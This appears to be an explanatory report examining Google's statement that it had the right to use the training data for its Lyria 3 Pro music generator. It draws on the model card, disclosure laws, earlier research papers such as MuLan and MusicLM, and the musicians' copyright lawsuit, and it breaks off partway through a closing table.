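# Google's statement that it had the right to use Lyria 3 Pro's training data

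## The Lyria 3 Pro launch and the wording of the statement

Lyria 3 Pro is an artificial intelligence model that generates songs, including vocals and lyrics, from written descriptions or images. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, developed it, and Google released it on 25 March 2026. Such models learn to make music from training data, which consists of recordings paired with text descriptions. Google has not said which recordings it used, but it has said that it and YouTube, which it owns, had a right to use the material under terms of service, agreements with partners, and applicable law. A group of independent musicians had already sued Google in Chicago, alleging that it trained Lyria 3 on their recordings without permission.

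### What Google launched

Google had introduced the base model, Lyria 3, five weeks earlier. Its blog post of 18 February, *A new way to express yourself*, presented the model as a feature of Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Users could describe a mood or a joke, or upload a photo, and receive a 30-second track with cover art. Google wrote that the aim was fun and self-expression, not a masterpiece. It also added Lyria 3 to Dream Track, a YouTube tool that makes soundtracks for short videos.

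Lyria 3 Pro makes tracks of up to three minutes, long enough for a complete song. According to Google's announcement, *Lyria 3 Pro*, the model also follows song structure better, so users can ask for an intro, a verse, a chorus or a bridge. Paying subscribers got it in the Gemini app. Google also added it to Google Vids, a video-making program; Vertex AI, a cloud service where businesses run Google's models; Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, which are for software developers; and ProducerAI, a songwriting tool that Google bought in February and renamed Flow Music in April.

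Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out Epidemic Sound* described Google as pitching the model against services that supply royalty-free background music to video makers. A three-minute song that a company can put in a game or a marketing video competes with working musicians far more directly than a 30-second joke song for a friend does. The origin of the training data therefore mattered more commercially in March than it had in February.

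### Why training raises a question of rights

A developer cannot train a music model on recordings without copying them. The developer collects them as audio files, removes duplicates and poor-quality items, attaches text descriptions and converts the sound into a compressed numerical form. *Lyria 3* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card (a short public description of a model), identifies the method behind Lyria 3 as latent diffusion. In latent diffusion, software adds random noise to the compressed recordings and the model learns to remove it. After enough training, the model can start from pure noise and follow a text prompt to generate music that nobody recorded. Copyright gives its owner control over copying, so each copy of a protected recording made during this process needs either the owner's permission or a legal rule that makes permission unnecessary.

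A recorded song normally carries two copyrights. The copyright in the sound recording, meaning the recorded performance, usually belongs to the performer or a record label, and the copyright in the musical composition, meaning the melody and lyrics, usually belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. Copying the recording also copies the composition. If a singer uploads a cover of another writer's song to YouTube, the singer can give permission to copy the recording, but permission to copy the composition has to come from the writer or the writer's publisher. A claim to have the right to use a track must therefore be true for both copyrights.

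PPC Land reported that a regional court in Munich ruled against Suno, a rival music generator, on 31 July 2026. GEMA, a collecting society that manages rights for many songwriters and publishers, had brought the case. The court ordered Suno to stop reproducing six musical works for training and set a penalty of 250,000 euros for each breach.

The usual way to obtain permission is a license, in which a rightsholder (whoever owns or controls the copyright) allows someone to use a work in stated ways. A license to stream a song does not automatically include permission to train a model on it. YouTube holds licenses for a great deal of music, and it uses a system called Content ID to handle music that people upload without permission. Rightsholders give YouTube reference files of their works, which YouTube turns into digital fingerprints and compares with new uploads. When it finds a match, it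 applies the policy that the rightsholder has chosen, which may be to block the video, collect the advertising income from it, or only track its viewership.

Content ID gives Google unusually good information about who claims which music on its platform, but it does not by itself give Google permission to train on that music. A label may let a fan's wedding video stay online in return for the advertising income, but its contract with YouTube determines whether it has also agreed to AI training.

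### The sentence and its three grounds

Near the end of the launch post, in a paragraph about responsibility, Google wrote that it designed and trained Lyria 3 using materials that it and YouTube had "a right to use under our terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law".

YouTube's terms of service are a standard contract that everyone who uploads accepts without negotiation, granting YouTube certain rights over the upload. Google did not specify in the post whose terms it meant by "our", but its later conduct suggests it meant YouTube's. Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno* reported that Google's main argument for dismissing the musicians' lawsuit was the royalty-free license they had granted by uploading.

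Partner agreements are contracts that Google or YouTube has negotiated with particular companies, such as labels, publishers and distributors. Their terms can differ between partners and are rarely public.

Applicable law is a different sort of ground, because a developer does not need permission for copying that the law already allows. In the United States, fair use allows some copying without a license, and courts weigh four statutory factors to decide when it applies. The European Union has exceptions for text and data mining, which let people copy works for automated analysis under set conditions.

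This last ground matters most for reading the sentence, because it means the statement could be true even if Google had no license for many of the recordings it trained on, as long as the law permitted the copying. Google did not say that it had licensed the music, that artists had consented, or that anyone had been paid. It also did not say which ground covered which recordings, so the wording would fit training data that came almost entirely from negotiated deals or almost entirely from ordinary uploads.

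The grammar is also ambiguous. Google joined the three grounds with "and", which more naturally means that each recording fell under at least one of them, but could mean that every recording satisfied all three. The sentence also lacks a word such as "only" or "exclusively", although most readers will take it to cover all the data, and Google presumably wanted them to.

The statement is also a legal conclusion rather than a description of a dataset. If Google had written that a particular label supplied a particular catalogue, the label could confirm or deny it. A court may have to decide whether the law gives Google a right to copy a recording for training, and Google could assert that right in good faith and still lose.

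### Earlier and later versions

Google did not write this wording for the March launch. In its 18 February post, it used a softer phrase, writing that it had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements" when it trained Lyria 3. That phrase describes an attitude, and a company with that attitude could conclude either that it needs a license or that it does not.

A reporter for the music trade magazine Billboard asked what the training had involved. According to MusicRadar's *A fun, unique way to express yourself*, a Google representative first repeated that the company had been mindful of copyright. When the reporter pressed, the representative gave the fuller answer that Google had the right to use the material, citing the three grounds. Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3*, a report on the February launch, contains nearly the same words, but the publication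 presented them as its own understanding of "mindful" and did not attribute them to a named person.

The musicians sued on 6 March. Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) describes a proposed class action in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, with the Chicago firefighter and songwriter David Woulard as lead plaintiff. On 25 March Google launched Lyria 3 Pro and included in the announcement its statement that it had the right to use the training data. A spokesperson had already given the same wording in response to a reporter's questions in February, so Google did not devise it as a reply to the lawsuit. The announcement made the wording more prominent, and Google published it when it knew, or could have known, that the question was before a court. Music Business Worldwide observed at the time that Google was "carefully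 choosing the language" about training.

Google then reused the sentence with small changes for different readers. On 7 April, Gupta and Miyara (2026), who both work in product management at Google Cloud, repeated it for business customers in *Build music generation into your apps with Lyria 3 models*. Their version covers "Lyria 3 models" in general, whereas the March sentence mentioned only Lyria 3. The post gives no further detail about the data, but it places the sentence under the heading "Commercial safety and responsible creation", which makes it a reassurance for companies that wonder whether they can safely sell, for example, a game with a Lyria soundtrack.

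On 6 May, *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* (Forsgren, 2026) repeated the statement, this time naming Lyria 3 Pro, and gave the same three grounds in the same order. Seth Forsgren, one of the musicians who started ProducerAI, was announcing a partnership with Believe, which develops artists and distributes their music, and his readers had recordings of their own to protect.

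Google's announcements of the next model, Lyria 3.5, omitted the statement. The post launching it in Flow Music on 29 July (Google, 2026) gave a short list of improvements to melody, lyrics, vocals and control, but did not mention training data, rights or licenses. Music Business Worldwide pointed out the omission and added that the post had no named author, whereas two product managers had signed the one in February. The Decoder's *Google's Lyria 3.5 music model now lets users edit individual track sections* reported that Google "didn't immediately respond" to the site's question about the training data. When the model reached the Gemini app on 4 September, Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026) did not mention the training data either.

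Neither of the two short product posts includes a rights statement that anyone could quote for Lyria 3.5. The omission is weak evidence of Google's position, because Google may think its earlier statement still applies, or its lawyers may have preferred to add nothing while the case continued.

### From "a right to use" to "licensed"

Some outlets reported Google's wording accurately. The Decoder's *Google launches AI music generator Lyria 3 Pro* has a headline about data that Google "has the right to use", quotes the exact words, and notes that the company would not share more. Other outlets changed the wording slightly. MusicRadar reported Google's answer to Billboard as a claim that it had trained "only" on such music, but the word "only" does not appear in the March sentence.

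Other writers went further and described the right as a license. *Gemini's Music Generator*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, says "Google licensed Lyria 3's training data" and calls this a significant change from Lyria 2, the previous model. The article also lists the training data among the things that Google had not disclosed. If the data are undisclosed, a reader outside Google cannot know that licenses cover them. Times of AI quoted Google's wording correctly but concluded that Google was positioning Lyria 3 Pro as "the licensed alternative", amid lawsuits by record labels over Suno and another music generator, Udio.

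These writers could turn out to be right in a narrow sense. The YouTube upload contract contains a license, and if that license covers AI training, any music Google took from uploads would be licensed. But readers of music news generally take "licensed" to mean that a label or an artist negotiated a deal for this particular use and got something in return. Google has not claimed that for Lyria 3. Any recordings Google used by relying on fair use would not be licensed in either sense.

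The strongest version of the statement concerns Lyria 3.5. On 6 September, Le Fil IA's *Google intègre la génération de musique par IA dans Gemini* (2026) said Google claimed to have trained the model exclusively on licensed content. Le Fil IA is a French news site that publishes articles written by AI agents without a human reading them first. It gave The Decoder as its source, so the attribution is third-hand. Neither of Google's launch posts for Lyria 3.5 contains this claim or a similar one. The claim would be a much larger commitment than the March wording because it would remove "applicable law" as a ground, and an AI-written summary is not enough to establish that Google made it.

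### Safeguards on what the model produces

Directly after the rights statement, in the same paragraph, Google listed several protections. If a user names an artist in a prompt, the model treats the name as "broad inspiration" and does not imitate that artist. Filters compare the finished track with existing content. Users must follow policies against violating other people's intellectual property. Every track also carries SynthID, an inaudible watermark that Google's software can detect. Users can upload a file to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it.

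Google has partly acknowledged the limits of these measures. In February it conceded that its approach "might not be foolproof" and invited people to report tracks that violated their rights. Google did not explain in its launch posts which existing content the filters compare tracks with, or how close a resemblance must be before they block a track. SynthID identifies Google's own output but does not detect whether a track resembles someone's song.

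Even perfect safeguards would not show whether Google had the right to use its training data, because they all operate after the model has been trained. A developer could copy a million recordings without any right to do so and then build a filter that blocks every output resembling one of them. A filter could also be useful when the training was lawful, since a model trained only on properly licensed songs might still reproduce one almost exactly. *Lyria 3*, Google DeepMind's product page for the model, does mention filtering the training data itself, but the purpose is to reduce harmful content, not to check ownership.

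Google's developer documentation for Lyria 3.5 describes filters that block requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics. Constantin (2026), in *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*, remarked that this comes close to describing what a Munich court had held Suno liable for. That is fair for outputs, but the order that PPC Land described also covered copying works for training and storing them inside the model, which a filter on the finished song does not prevent.

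## What Google disclosed about the training data and what it withheld

The main public description of Lyria 3's training data is the model card that Google DeepMind released with the model on 18 February. Google updated the card in March, the month it launched Lyria 3 Pro, and noted that the card covers Lyria 3 "and subsequent versions". The card therefore applies to Lyria 3 Pro and, read literally, to Lyria 3.5. Google did not indicate what it changed in March or say whether the later models were trained on the same recordings as the first.

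### The model card

Google described the dataset in nineteen words, saying that Lyria 3 learned from audio with text captions "at different levels of detail". It gave no example. One caption might name only a genre and another might describe the instruments, tempo and mood, so that the model could follow both short and long prompts. Google did not say who wrote the captions, or whether software did. It also listed lyrics among the model's outputs but did not describe any collection of lyrics used to train it. Permission to train on lyrics would have to come from the owners of the compositions.

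The card gives slightly more detail on how Google cleaned the data. Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same item, which matters because a generative model is more likely to reproduce something that appears many times in its training data. Safety filtering removes harmful material. Google wrote that quality filtering would improve "training data reliability and compliance", but did not specify what the data had to comply with. None of these steps reveals where the recordings came from. Duplicates occur both in YouTube uploads and in a label's catalogue, where the same track may appear on a single, an album and a compilation.

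Much of this passage is stock wording. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, one of the general models behind Google's assistant, contains nearly the same sentence. That version also lists "honoring robots.txt", a file in which a website's owner tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Google may have left this item out of the Lyria card because it did not crawl the web for music and used recordings it already held, through YouTube or its partners. But the omission could just as well be an editing accident, so it is weak evidence of how Google got the recordings.

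Google left most of what a rightsholder would want to know out of the card. It named no source of recordings, whether a label, a website or YouTube, and gave no number of songs or hours and no collection dates. It did not identify any owners, mention licenses or payment, or describe a way for musicians to find out whether their recordings were in the data or to keep them out. By comparison, it used more than a hundred words to describe the chips on which it trained the model. Google mentioned intellectual property only in the acceptable use rules, where it tells users not to violate other people's rights. The card also lacks the rights statement, although Google updated the card in the same month that it published the statement.

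A short model card is not suspicious in itself, because Google presents its cards as summaries of essential information for developers, and silence about data is common across the industry. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that even developers that let anyone download their models, such as DeepSeek, do not open their datasets to inspection.

Musicians cannot easily get the answer from the model either. The same paper treats determining whether a model has trained on a given item as a research problem, and adds that what it means for an item to be "in" the training data is itself fuzzy. The paper is mainly about language models, but the difficulty also applies to music. If Lyria generated a melody close to a songwriter's own, the songwriter could not tell whether the model had learned from the original upload, a fan's copy, a cover version or many songs in the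 same style.

Disclosure can also vary in detail, as the paper explains. The least detailed kind acknowledges that the developer used a certain dataset, and the most detailed tracks individual documents or passages. For a music model, the first might be a sentence naming YouTube or a label's catalogue and the second a searchable list of tracks, but the card contains neither.

### Google's answers to reporters

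In March, The Decoder reported that Google would say nothing beyond its statement that it had the right to use the training data. In June, the technology site The Verge asked whether Google was using YouTube videos to train Lyria 3, and Google declined to comment (O'Brien, 2026, *Google won't just admit it's feeding YouTube creators to its music AI*).

By then Google had asked the court to dismiss the musicians' lawsuit for failing to state a valid claim. In its motion, Google called the claim that it had trained on the plaintiffs' works an "unsupported hypothesis". It then argued that the license in YouTube's terms of service would have authorized the training anyway. O'Brien described this as standard hedging for a legal filing, and defendants do often argue both that a plaintiff can't prove a fact and that the fact would make no difference. Google neither admitted nor denied using YouTube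 uploads for Lyria. Still, the musicians' hypothesis lacks support partly because Google has not published the information that would confirm or refute it.

Google has been more open about other models. In April 2024 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, told Bloomberg that "some portion" of YouTube videos might go into training models like Gemini. Later that year YouTube wrote in a blog post that it used uploads to improve products across YouTube and Google, including through "machine learning and AI applications".

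The clearest acknowledgement came in June 2025, in CNBC's *Creators say they didn't know Google uses YouTube to train AI*. An unnamed source told CNBC that Google was using YouTube's catalogue of 20 billion videos to train Gemini and Veo 3, which generates video with sound. Google confirmed that it trained AI models on YouTube videos, but said that it used only a subset, whose size it did not specify, and that it honored specific agreements with creators. TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'* added that creators could not opt out of this training.

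O'Brien thought it "safe to assume" from these statements that Google had also used YouTube for Lyria. The assumption is reasonable, since Google had already trained Veo 3, which also produces audio, on YouTube videos. The rights statement is perhaps better evidence, because Google would have had little reason to cite its terms of service if the data contained nothing that users had uploaded.

Even so, Google qualified its earlier admissions, and they concern other models. Negotiated contracts with labels and publishers also matter more for music than for anything else on YouTube, and a promise to honor specific agreements could have kept a lot of music out of the training data. Uploads probably contributed something to Lyria 3, but it is unknown how much they contributed or whose they were.

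### California's disclosure law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to publish much of what Google left out of the card. The law applies to developers that make such systems available to the public in California, and it defines generative AI to include systems that produce "text, images, video, and audio" resembling their training data. *California's AB 2013* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, names Google among the companies the law obviously covers.

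A music generator in a public app fits that definition. The exemptions concern security, aircraft and national defense, so none would apply to Google's generator. Developers must post their documentation before they release a system or a substantial modification of it, such as a new version. Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro both came out after the law took effect.

The law requires a "high-level summary" with twelve items. *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, lists them, and the table below compares them with the Lyria 3 model card. The law does not require Google to put the answers in a model card, so an empty entry does not prove a violation.

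| Item required by AB 2013 | Information in the Lyria 3 model card |
|---|---|
| Sources and owners of the datasets | None |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| Number of data points, which may be an estimate | None |
| Types of data, including any labels | Audio with text captions |
| Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, or is all in the public domain | None |
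| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | None |
| Whether the data includes personal information | None |
| Whether the data includes aggregate consumer information | None |
| Cleaning and other processing, with its purpose | Deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering |
| Period of collection | None |
| Date of first use in development | None |
| Use of synthetic data, meaning data that AI generated | None |

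The items on copyright and licensing bear most directly on the rights statement, but short answers to them would be of limited use. Licensed music is still copyrighted, so a developer would answer "yes" to the copyright question whether or not it had licensed the music. A "yes" to the licensing question would not show how much of the data was licensed, and Google could base that answer on the standard license in YouTube's upload terms. The first item is probably the most useful to a musician, because a developer that answered it fully would have to name its sources and their owners.

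The law gives developers a lot of discretion. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure* notes that lawmakers did not define "high-level" and provided no compliance mechanism. Davis+Gilbert also found no specific penalty in the text. As a result, the first disclosures differed. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on all twelve items and Anthropic's as more structured, and expects other developers to follow their example.

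Google also posted documentation by 1 January, according to Davis+Gilbert. Lyria 3 came out seven weeks later, and no AB 2013 document specific to it or to Lyria 3 Pro has been found.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general shortly before AB 2013 took effect, arguing that the law was unconstitutional. The law took effect on schedule anyway. In late January, Davis+Gilbert still considered the case a source of uncertainty, along with a White House executive order that could lead to a federal challenge.

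### The European summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty with stronger enforcement, but it probably does not apply to Lyria 3. The Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, following an official template. The summary should help rightsholders judge what types of content a provider used and how far it respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office has since been investigating compliance, and providers that fall short risk fines, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a research group's online tracker of the summaries.

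The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) directly address whether a music generator counts as general-purpose. Under their rough test, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that passes this test is still not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks.

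One of the Commission's examples is a model that was trained with 10²⁴ operations and generates music, including lyrics, from text prompts. It passes the first part because the Commission counts sung lyrics as speech. If making music is all it can do well, it fails the second part and the duty does not apply.

Lyria 3 closely resembles this example. Google has not published how much computation the training took, but the figure would not matter if the model can only make music. Lyria 3 also writes lyrics and accepts photographs as prompts, but these abilities are weak evidence that it is more versatile than the Commission's imaginary model, since both serve the task of producing a song. However, the guidelines are not binding. The Commission says each case needs its own assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

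The AI Accountability Lab's lists are consistent with this reading. The group had found 80 summaries and counted 46 models for which it thought the Act required a summary but could not find one. Google's Veo 3.1 is among the 46, but Lyria is on neither list. The group calls its analysis preliminary, so Lyria's absence does not establish that it is exempt. Still, Google may have to publish a summary for its video generator but not for its music generator, even though both may have been trained on the same YouTube videos.

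Google has published summaries for two families of models. The one for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July 2026, about eight months after the model's release. A second, under the same title and dated 31 July, covers Gemma 4. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, had complained in December 2025 that Google, like OpenAI, offered only very brief descriptions in its model cards. Google did not name Lyria among the members of the Gemini family, so the Gemini 3 Pro summary does not cover Lyria just because users can reach it through the Gemini app.

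The Gemini document gives an idea of what useful information musicians would get if the duty did apply to Lyria. The template requires the provider to report the amount of audio in broad bands, the highest of which is over a million hours. The provider must also state whether it has made commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, and for which kinds of content.

In its free-text answers, Google described the audio as recorded sound that includes speech and sound effects, and did not mention music. Where the template asks for the most relevant internet domains that Google crawled, it listed sectors such as education and government. Under data from its own services, it gave the example of chats with the Gemini app and did not name YouTube, though it had confirmed to CNBC a year earlier that it trained AI models on YouTube videos. Google also described a setting that lets web publishers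 keep crawled pages out of some Gemini training, but it mentioned no equivalent for people who upload videos.

The AI Accountability Lab gave the Gemini summary a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, which was about average. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticized Google for using a single document for a whole family of models, because readers cannot tell which data went into which model. Rightsholders need that information to object to a particular use. The Lyria card has the same weakness, since it covers every version from Lyria 3 onwards.

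### Protection for business customers

A company that puts a Lyria soundtrack in an advertisement has a narrower concern than a musician does, namely who would pay if a rightsholder sued. Suppliers often address this with an indemnity, a contractual promise to pay a customer's legal costs and damages. A training-data indemnity would cover claims that the supplier broke the law by training the model on someone's work, while an output indemnity would cover claims about a particular generated track. A customer could need the training-data indemnity even if Lyria's output filters worked perfectly.

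Lyria 3 Pro was still in preview on Google Cloud when Google last updated the model's documentation there on 10 July. Customers may use it commercially under Google's "Pre-GA Offerings Terms", which cover products that are not yet generally available. Google does not mention an indemnity in the documentation, and Gupta and Miyara did not mention one when they presented Lyria 3 to businesses in April. Customers would have to check the preview terms and their own contracts to learn whether Google would cover them.

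Even a generous indemnity would not be evidence that Google had licensed the music. An indemnity is an agreement between a supplier and its customer about who pays if there is a claim, and the owner of the recording is not a party to it and need not have given permission. A supplier might offer one because it holds licenses for everything in its dataset. It might equally offer one because it expects to win in court on fair use, or because it thinks rightsholders will rarely sue its customers and the extra sales are worth the risk.

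## What Google's research papers say about its music datasets

Google's researchers have said more about the data behind three earlier music models, MuLan (2022), MusicLM (2023) and Magenta RealTime (2025), than Google has said about the data behind Lyria 3. Their papers show how much music Google had gathered by then and, less clearly, what kind. None of the papers describes Lyria 3, and the first two predate the original Lyria, which Google announced in November 2023. The musicians suing Google still rely on all three models as evidence about Lyria 3.

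### MuLan

MuLan estimates how well a piece of music matches a piece of text. It does not generate music, but it can be used to search a catalogue or interpret a prompt. *MuLan* (Huang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's two neural networks, one for audio and one for text. Each network converts its input into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that works like a position on a map. The researchers trained the networks on ten-second music clips, each paired with text attached to the recording, until true pairs lay close together on the map and mismatched pairs lay far apart.

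To get enough pairs, the researchers started with 50 million "internet music videos". They took 30 seconds of sound from each, starting 30 seconds in, and used a music detector to discard any clip that was less than half music. About 44 million clips remained, which the researchers said came to nearly 370,000 hours.

The text came from the videos' titles, tags, descriptions and comments, and from the titles of 171 million playlists. It included artist names, song titles and album names, so the dataset could have been used to identify many of the performers, but the researchers did not publish a list of them.

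The researchers also did not name the website that hosted the videos. YouTube is the obvious candidate, because Google owns it and its videos come with this kind of text. A smaller part of the training data certainly came from YouTube. The researchers added about two million ten-second clips from AudioSet, a labeled collection of sounds that Google drew from YouTube videos, as the musicians note in their *Complaint* (2026). Those clips total roughly 5,600 hours, and many are not music.

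### MusicLM

MusicLM generates music from text descriptions. Few recordings come with good written descriptions, so during training, Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023), in *MusicLM*, gave the generator MuLan's embedding of each recording in place of a caption. When a user later typed a prompt, the system supplied MuLan's embedding of the text instead. This substitution worked because MuLan places matching music and text close together. It let the researchers train the generator on a huge collection of recordings without captions.

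The generator predicts one token after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. Each token is a numbered code for a tiny piece of sound. The first stage produces 25 "semantic" tokens per second, which largely determine the rhythm and part of the melody. Later stages add 600 "acoustic" tokens per second for finer detail, and software then turns the result into audio.

The researchers trained these stages on five million clips totaling 280,000 hours. The average clip was therefore about three minutes and 20 seconds long, close to the length of a whole song. Most of the clips were probably complete or nearly complete tracks, although a mixture of long and short recordings could produce the same average. If a musician's song was in this dataset, Google probably copied all of it, whereas the MuLan researchers kept only 30 seconds of each video. MusicLM's training software cut random excerpts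 of up to 30 seconds instead of processing whole songs at once, and it went through the dataset several times.

Agostinelli and colleagues said they trained two supporting models, which represent audio, on a smaller dataset from the Free Music Archive. They did not name the source of the five million clips. Neither they nor the MuLan researchers mentioned a license for their main dataset.

### The memorization test

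Agostinelli and colleagues acknowledged a risk of "potential misappropriation of creative content", and they tested whether MusicLM would reproduce music from its training data. They gave the model the MuLan embedding and up to ten seconds of semantic tokens from each of a random selection of training recordings, and had it generate the next five seconds. They then compared the output with what came next in the recording. The test was demanding in one respect, because a model is more likely to reproduce a song when given the song's own tokens than when given an ordinary text prompt.

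Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, even with the full ten seconds as a prompt. Different tokens can sound alike, so the researchers also looked for approximate matches. They compared how often each token occurred in the two passages, allowing for tokens that represent similar sounds, and set a threshold that unrelated passages would meet less than 0.01% of the time. About 1% of the examples met it. Longer prompts produced more approximate matches, but a few appeared even when the model received only the embedding. The closest matches tended to have little variety in their tokens, and some may have been so repetitive that a model could continue them correctly without having memorized them.

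If these percentages held for all five million clips, MusicLM could have continued up to 10,000 of them exactly and about 50,000 approximately. But the researchers tested only the model's first stage. The later stages add variation, so two passages with identical semantic tokens can still sound different.

Evans, Parker and colleagues later tested for copying in a latent diffusion model, the type that Google used for Lyria 3. In *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024), they first found 5,566 repeated recordings in their training data. They then listened to the 50 generated tracks closest to the training music and found no copying. They checked the model's ordinary output, while the MusicLM researchers tried to provoke copying. Google DeepMind did not report either kind of test in the Lyria 3 model card, and MusicLM's copying rates cannot be used to estimate Lyria 3's because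 the two models work so differently.

The MusicLM researchers concluded that the risks needed more work and wrote that "we have no plans to release models at this point". They were also concerned that the model would reflect biases in its training data, serve underrepresented cultures poorly and invite cultural appropriation. The musicians cite this passage as evidence that Google knew its training practices were legally risky. It is weak evidence for that, since the researchers addressed the risk of misappropriation by testing what the model might reproduce and did not discuss whether Google needed permission to train it. In May 2023, four months after the paper appeared, Google let the public try MusicLM through AI Test Kitchen, its app for experimental AI tools.

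### "44 million clips and 280,000 hours"

In the first paragraph of their complaint, the musicians accuse Google of copying "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music". They later correctly attribute the first figure to the MuLan paper and the second to the MusicLM paper, but the opening phrase is easy to mistake for a description of one dataset, and some reports made that mistake. For example, ValueTheMarkets' *Independent Musicians Challenge Google's Use of YouTube Content for AI Music Generation* describes 44 million YouTube clips totaling about 280,000 hours, and reports the allegation that Google used them for Lyria 3.

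The 44 million clips cannot have lasted 280,000 hours in total, because each would then be about 23 seconds long, and MuLan's clips were 30 seconds long.

| Model | Clips | Total hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan | About 44 million | About 367,000 | 30 seconds |
| MusicLM | 5 million | 280,000 | About 200 seconds |

The two totals add up to about 647,000 hours, but that sum would count some music twice if the MusicLM recordings came from the same videos. Neither paper says whether the datasets overlap.

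There is some reason to mention the figures together, because MusicLM relied on a MuLan model that Google had already trained, so both datasets influenced what MusicLM produced. But neither paper is evidence of how many recordings Google used for Lyria 3. The musicians allege that the Lyria datasets were "substantially larger", and Google has published no figure that would confirm or refute this.

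### Magenta RealTime

Google gave a clearer account of the data for Magenta RealTime, which generates a continuous stream of music that users can steer as they listen. Magenta, a Google research project on AI and music, released it in June 2025 as an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run. Magenta said it had trained the model on about 190,000 hours of stock music, most of it instrumental. Libraries license stock music for uses such as videos and advertisements. A developer can get rights to large amounts of it from a few suppliers, which is much harder with commercially released songs.

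This disclosure was also limited. In *Magenta RealTime*, a blog post about the release, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that there were no details yet about the training data and that he hoped the forthcoming paper would include them. That paper, *Live Music Models* (Caillon, McWilliams and colleagues, 2025), added only that the music came from "various providers". It did not name the providers or explain what their contracts allowed.

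At one point in their complaint, the musicians mistakenly describe the stock music as being "under permissive licenses". In Magenta's announcement, that phrase refers to the licenses under which Google released the model's code and weights. Google probably had permission to use the stock music, but the terms of that permission are not public.

Caillon and colleagues also introduced Lyria RealTime, a related but more powerful model that Google keeps on its own servers and offers to developers. They did not state the source or size of its training data, although Google disclosed the type and amount of music used to train the model it gave away.

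### What Lyria 3's vocals suggest

The musicians compare Lyria 3 with Magenta RealTime, which Google trained on stock music and which produces mostly instrumental music. Lyria 3 generates realistic vocals with lyrics and covers many genres. The musicians argue that a model trained only on stock or public-domain music could not do this, and that the difference in quality shows how much Google gained from their copyrighted work.

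Part of this argument is persuasive. Lyria 3 could hardly have learned to sing words without recordings of people singing, so its training data almost certainly contained much more vocal music than Magenta RealTime's. Magenta attributed its model's weakness in vocals and non-Western styles to the training data and directed users who wanted a broader range of styles to Lyria RealTime.

Lyria RealTime is a better comparison to Magenta RealTime than Lyria 3 is, because it has the same general architecture. The researchers built its controls for turning vocals on or off by separating vocals from the other sounds in the training recordings, which suggests that at least some of those recordings contained singing. The comparison is still imperfect because Lyria RealTime has an additional component that improves the sound. *DEMON* (2026), a paper about another real-time music generator, also notes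 that Google has not disclosed the size of Lyria RealTime.

Between Magenta RealTime and Lyria 3, far more differs than the data:

- **Size:** Magenta RealTime has about 800 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, because Google wanted it to run eventually on ordinary computers. Lyria 3 runs in Google's data centers and may be much larger.
- **Architecture:** Magenta RealTime generates two seconds at a time and takes only the previous ten seconds into account. It could not plan a verse and a chorus even if Google had trained it on every pop song ever recorded.
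- **Lyrics:** Magenta RealTime does not take lyrics as an input, so users cannot give it words to sing.
- **Later training:** Google refined Lyria 3 with feedback from people and from automated critics, which can improve a model's output without adding any recordings.

In June 2026, Magenta released Magenta RealTime 2, which is about three times as large as the original Magenta RealTime and has a new architecture. It learned from only about 71,000 hours of stock music, less than 40% of the amount used for the original, but it responds about 15 times faster and can follow notes that a musician plays on a keyboard. These improvements suggest that size and architecture matter, and they show that Google did not need more recordings to add abilities. But the training music was again mostly instrumental, and Magenta did not list singing lyrics among the new features. This supports the view that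 a model's singing depends mainly on the recordings it learns from.

The musicians' argument is much weaker as evidence that Google used music without permission, because the quality of the singing cannot show whether the singers on the training recordings consented. The musicians contrast stock music with copyrighted music, but stock music is usually copyrighted too, and a company can license vocal recordings as well as instrumental ones. The partner agreements that Google cited in its rights statement could cover a label's vocal catalogue. Google has also obtained vocals specifically for training. Agostinelli and colleagues acquired recordings of people humming and singing for a version of MusicLM that could follow a hummed tune. Such recordings probably would not be enough for Lyria 3's range of styles, but a deal with a large label or distributor could be.

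The MuLan paper also cannot show that Google used these musicians' songs. The musicians argue mainly that a dataset of tens of millions of clips from internet videos would probably include their work. This is a fair argument about MuLan, at least for musicians whose music was on YouTube when Google collected the videos, but it applies to Lyria 3 only if Google used the same recordings or a similarly broad collection. In July 2026, Google again disputed that the musicians had properly alleged any training on their works, according to MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing musicians' US copyright claims over YouTube uploads* (2026).

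### Documented and inferred links to Lyria 3

The connections between these projects vary in how well the public record supports them:

| Connection | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MusicLM used the MuLan model | Documented | Agostinelli and colleagues |
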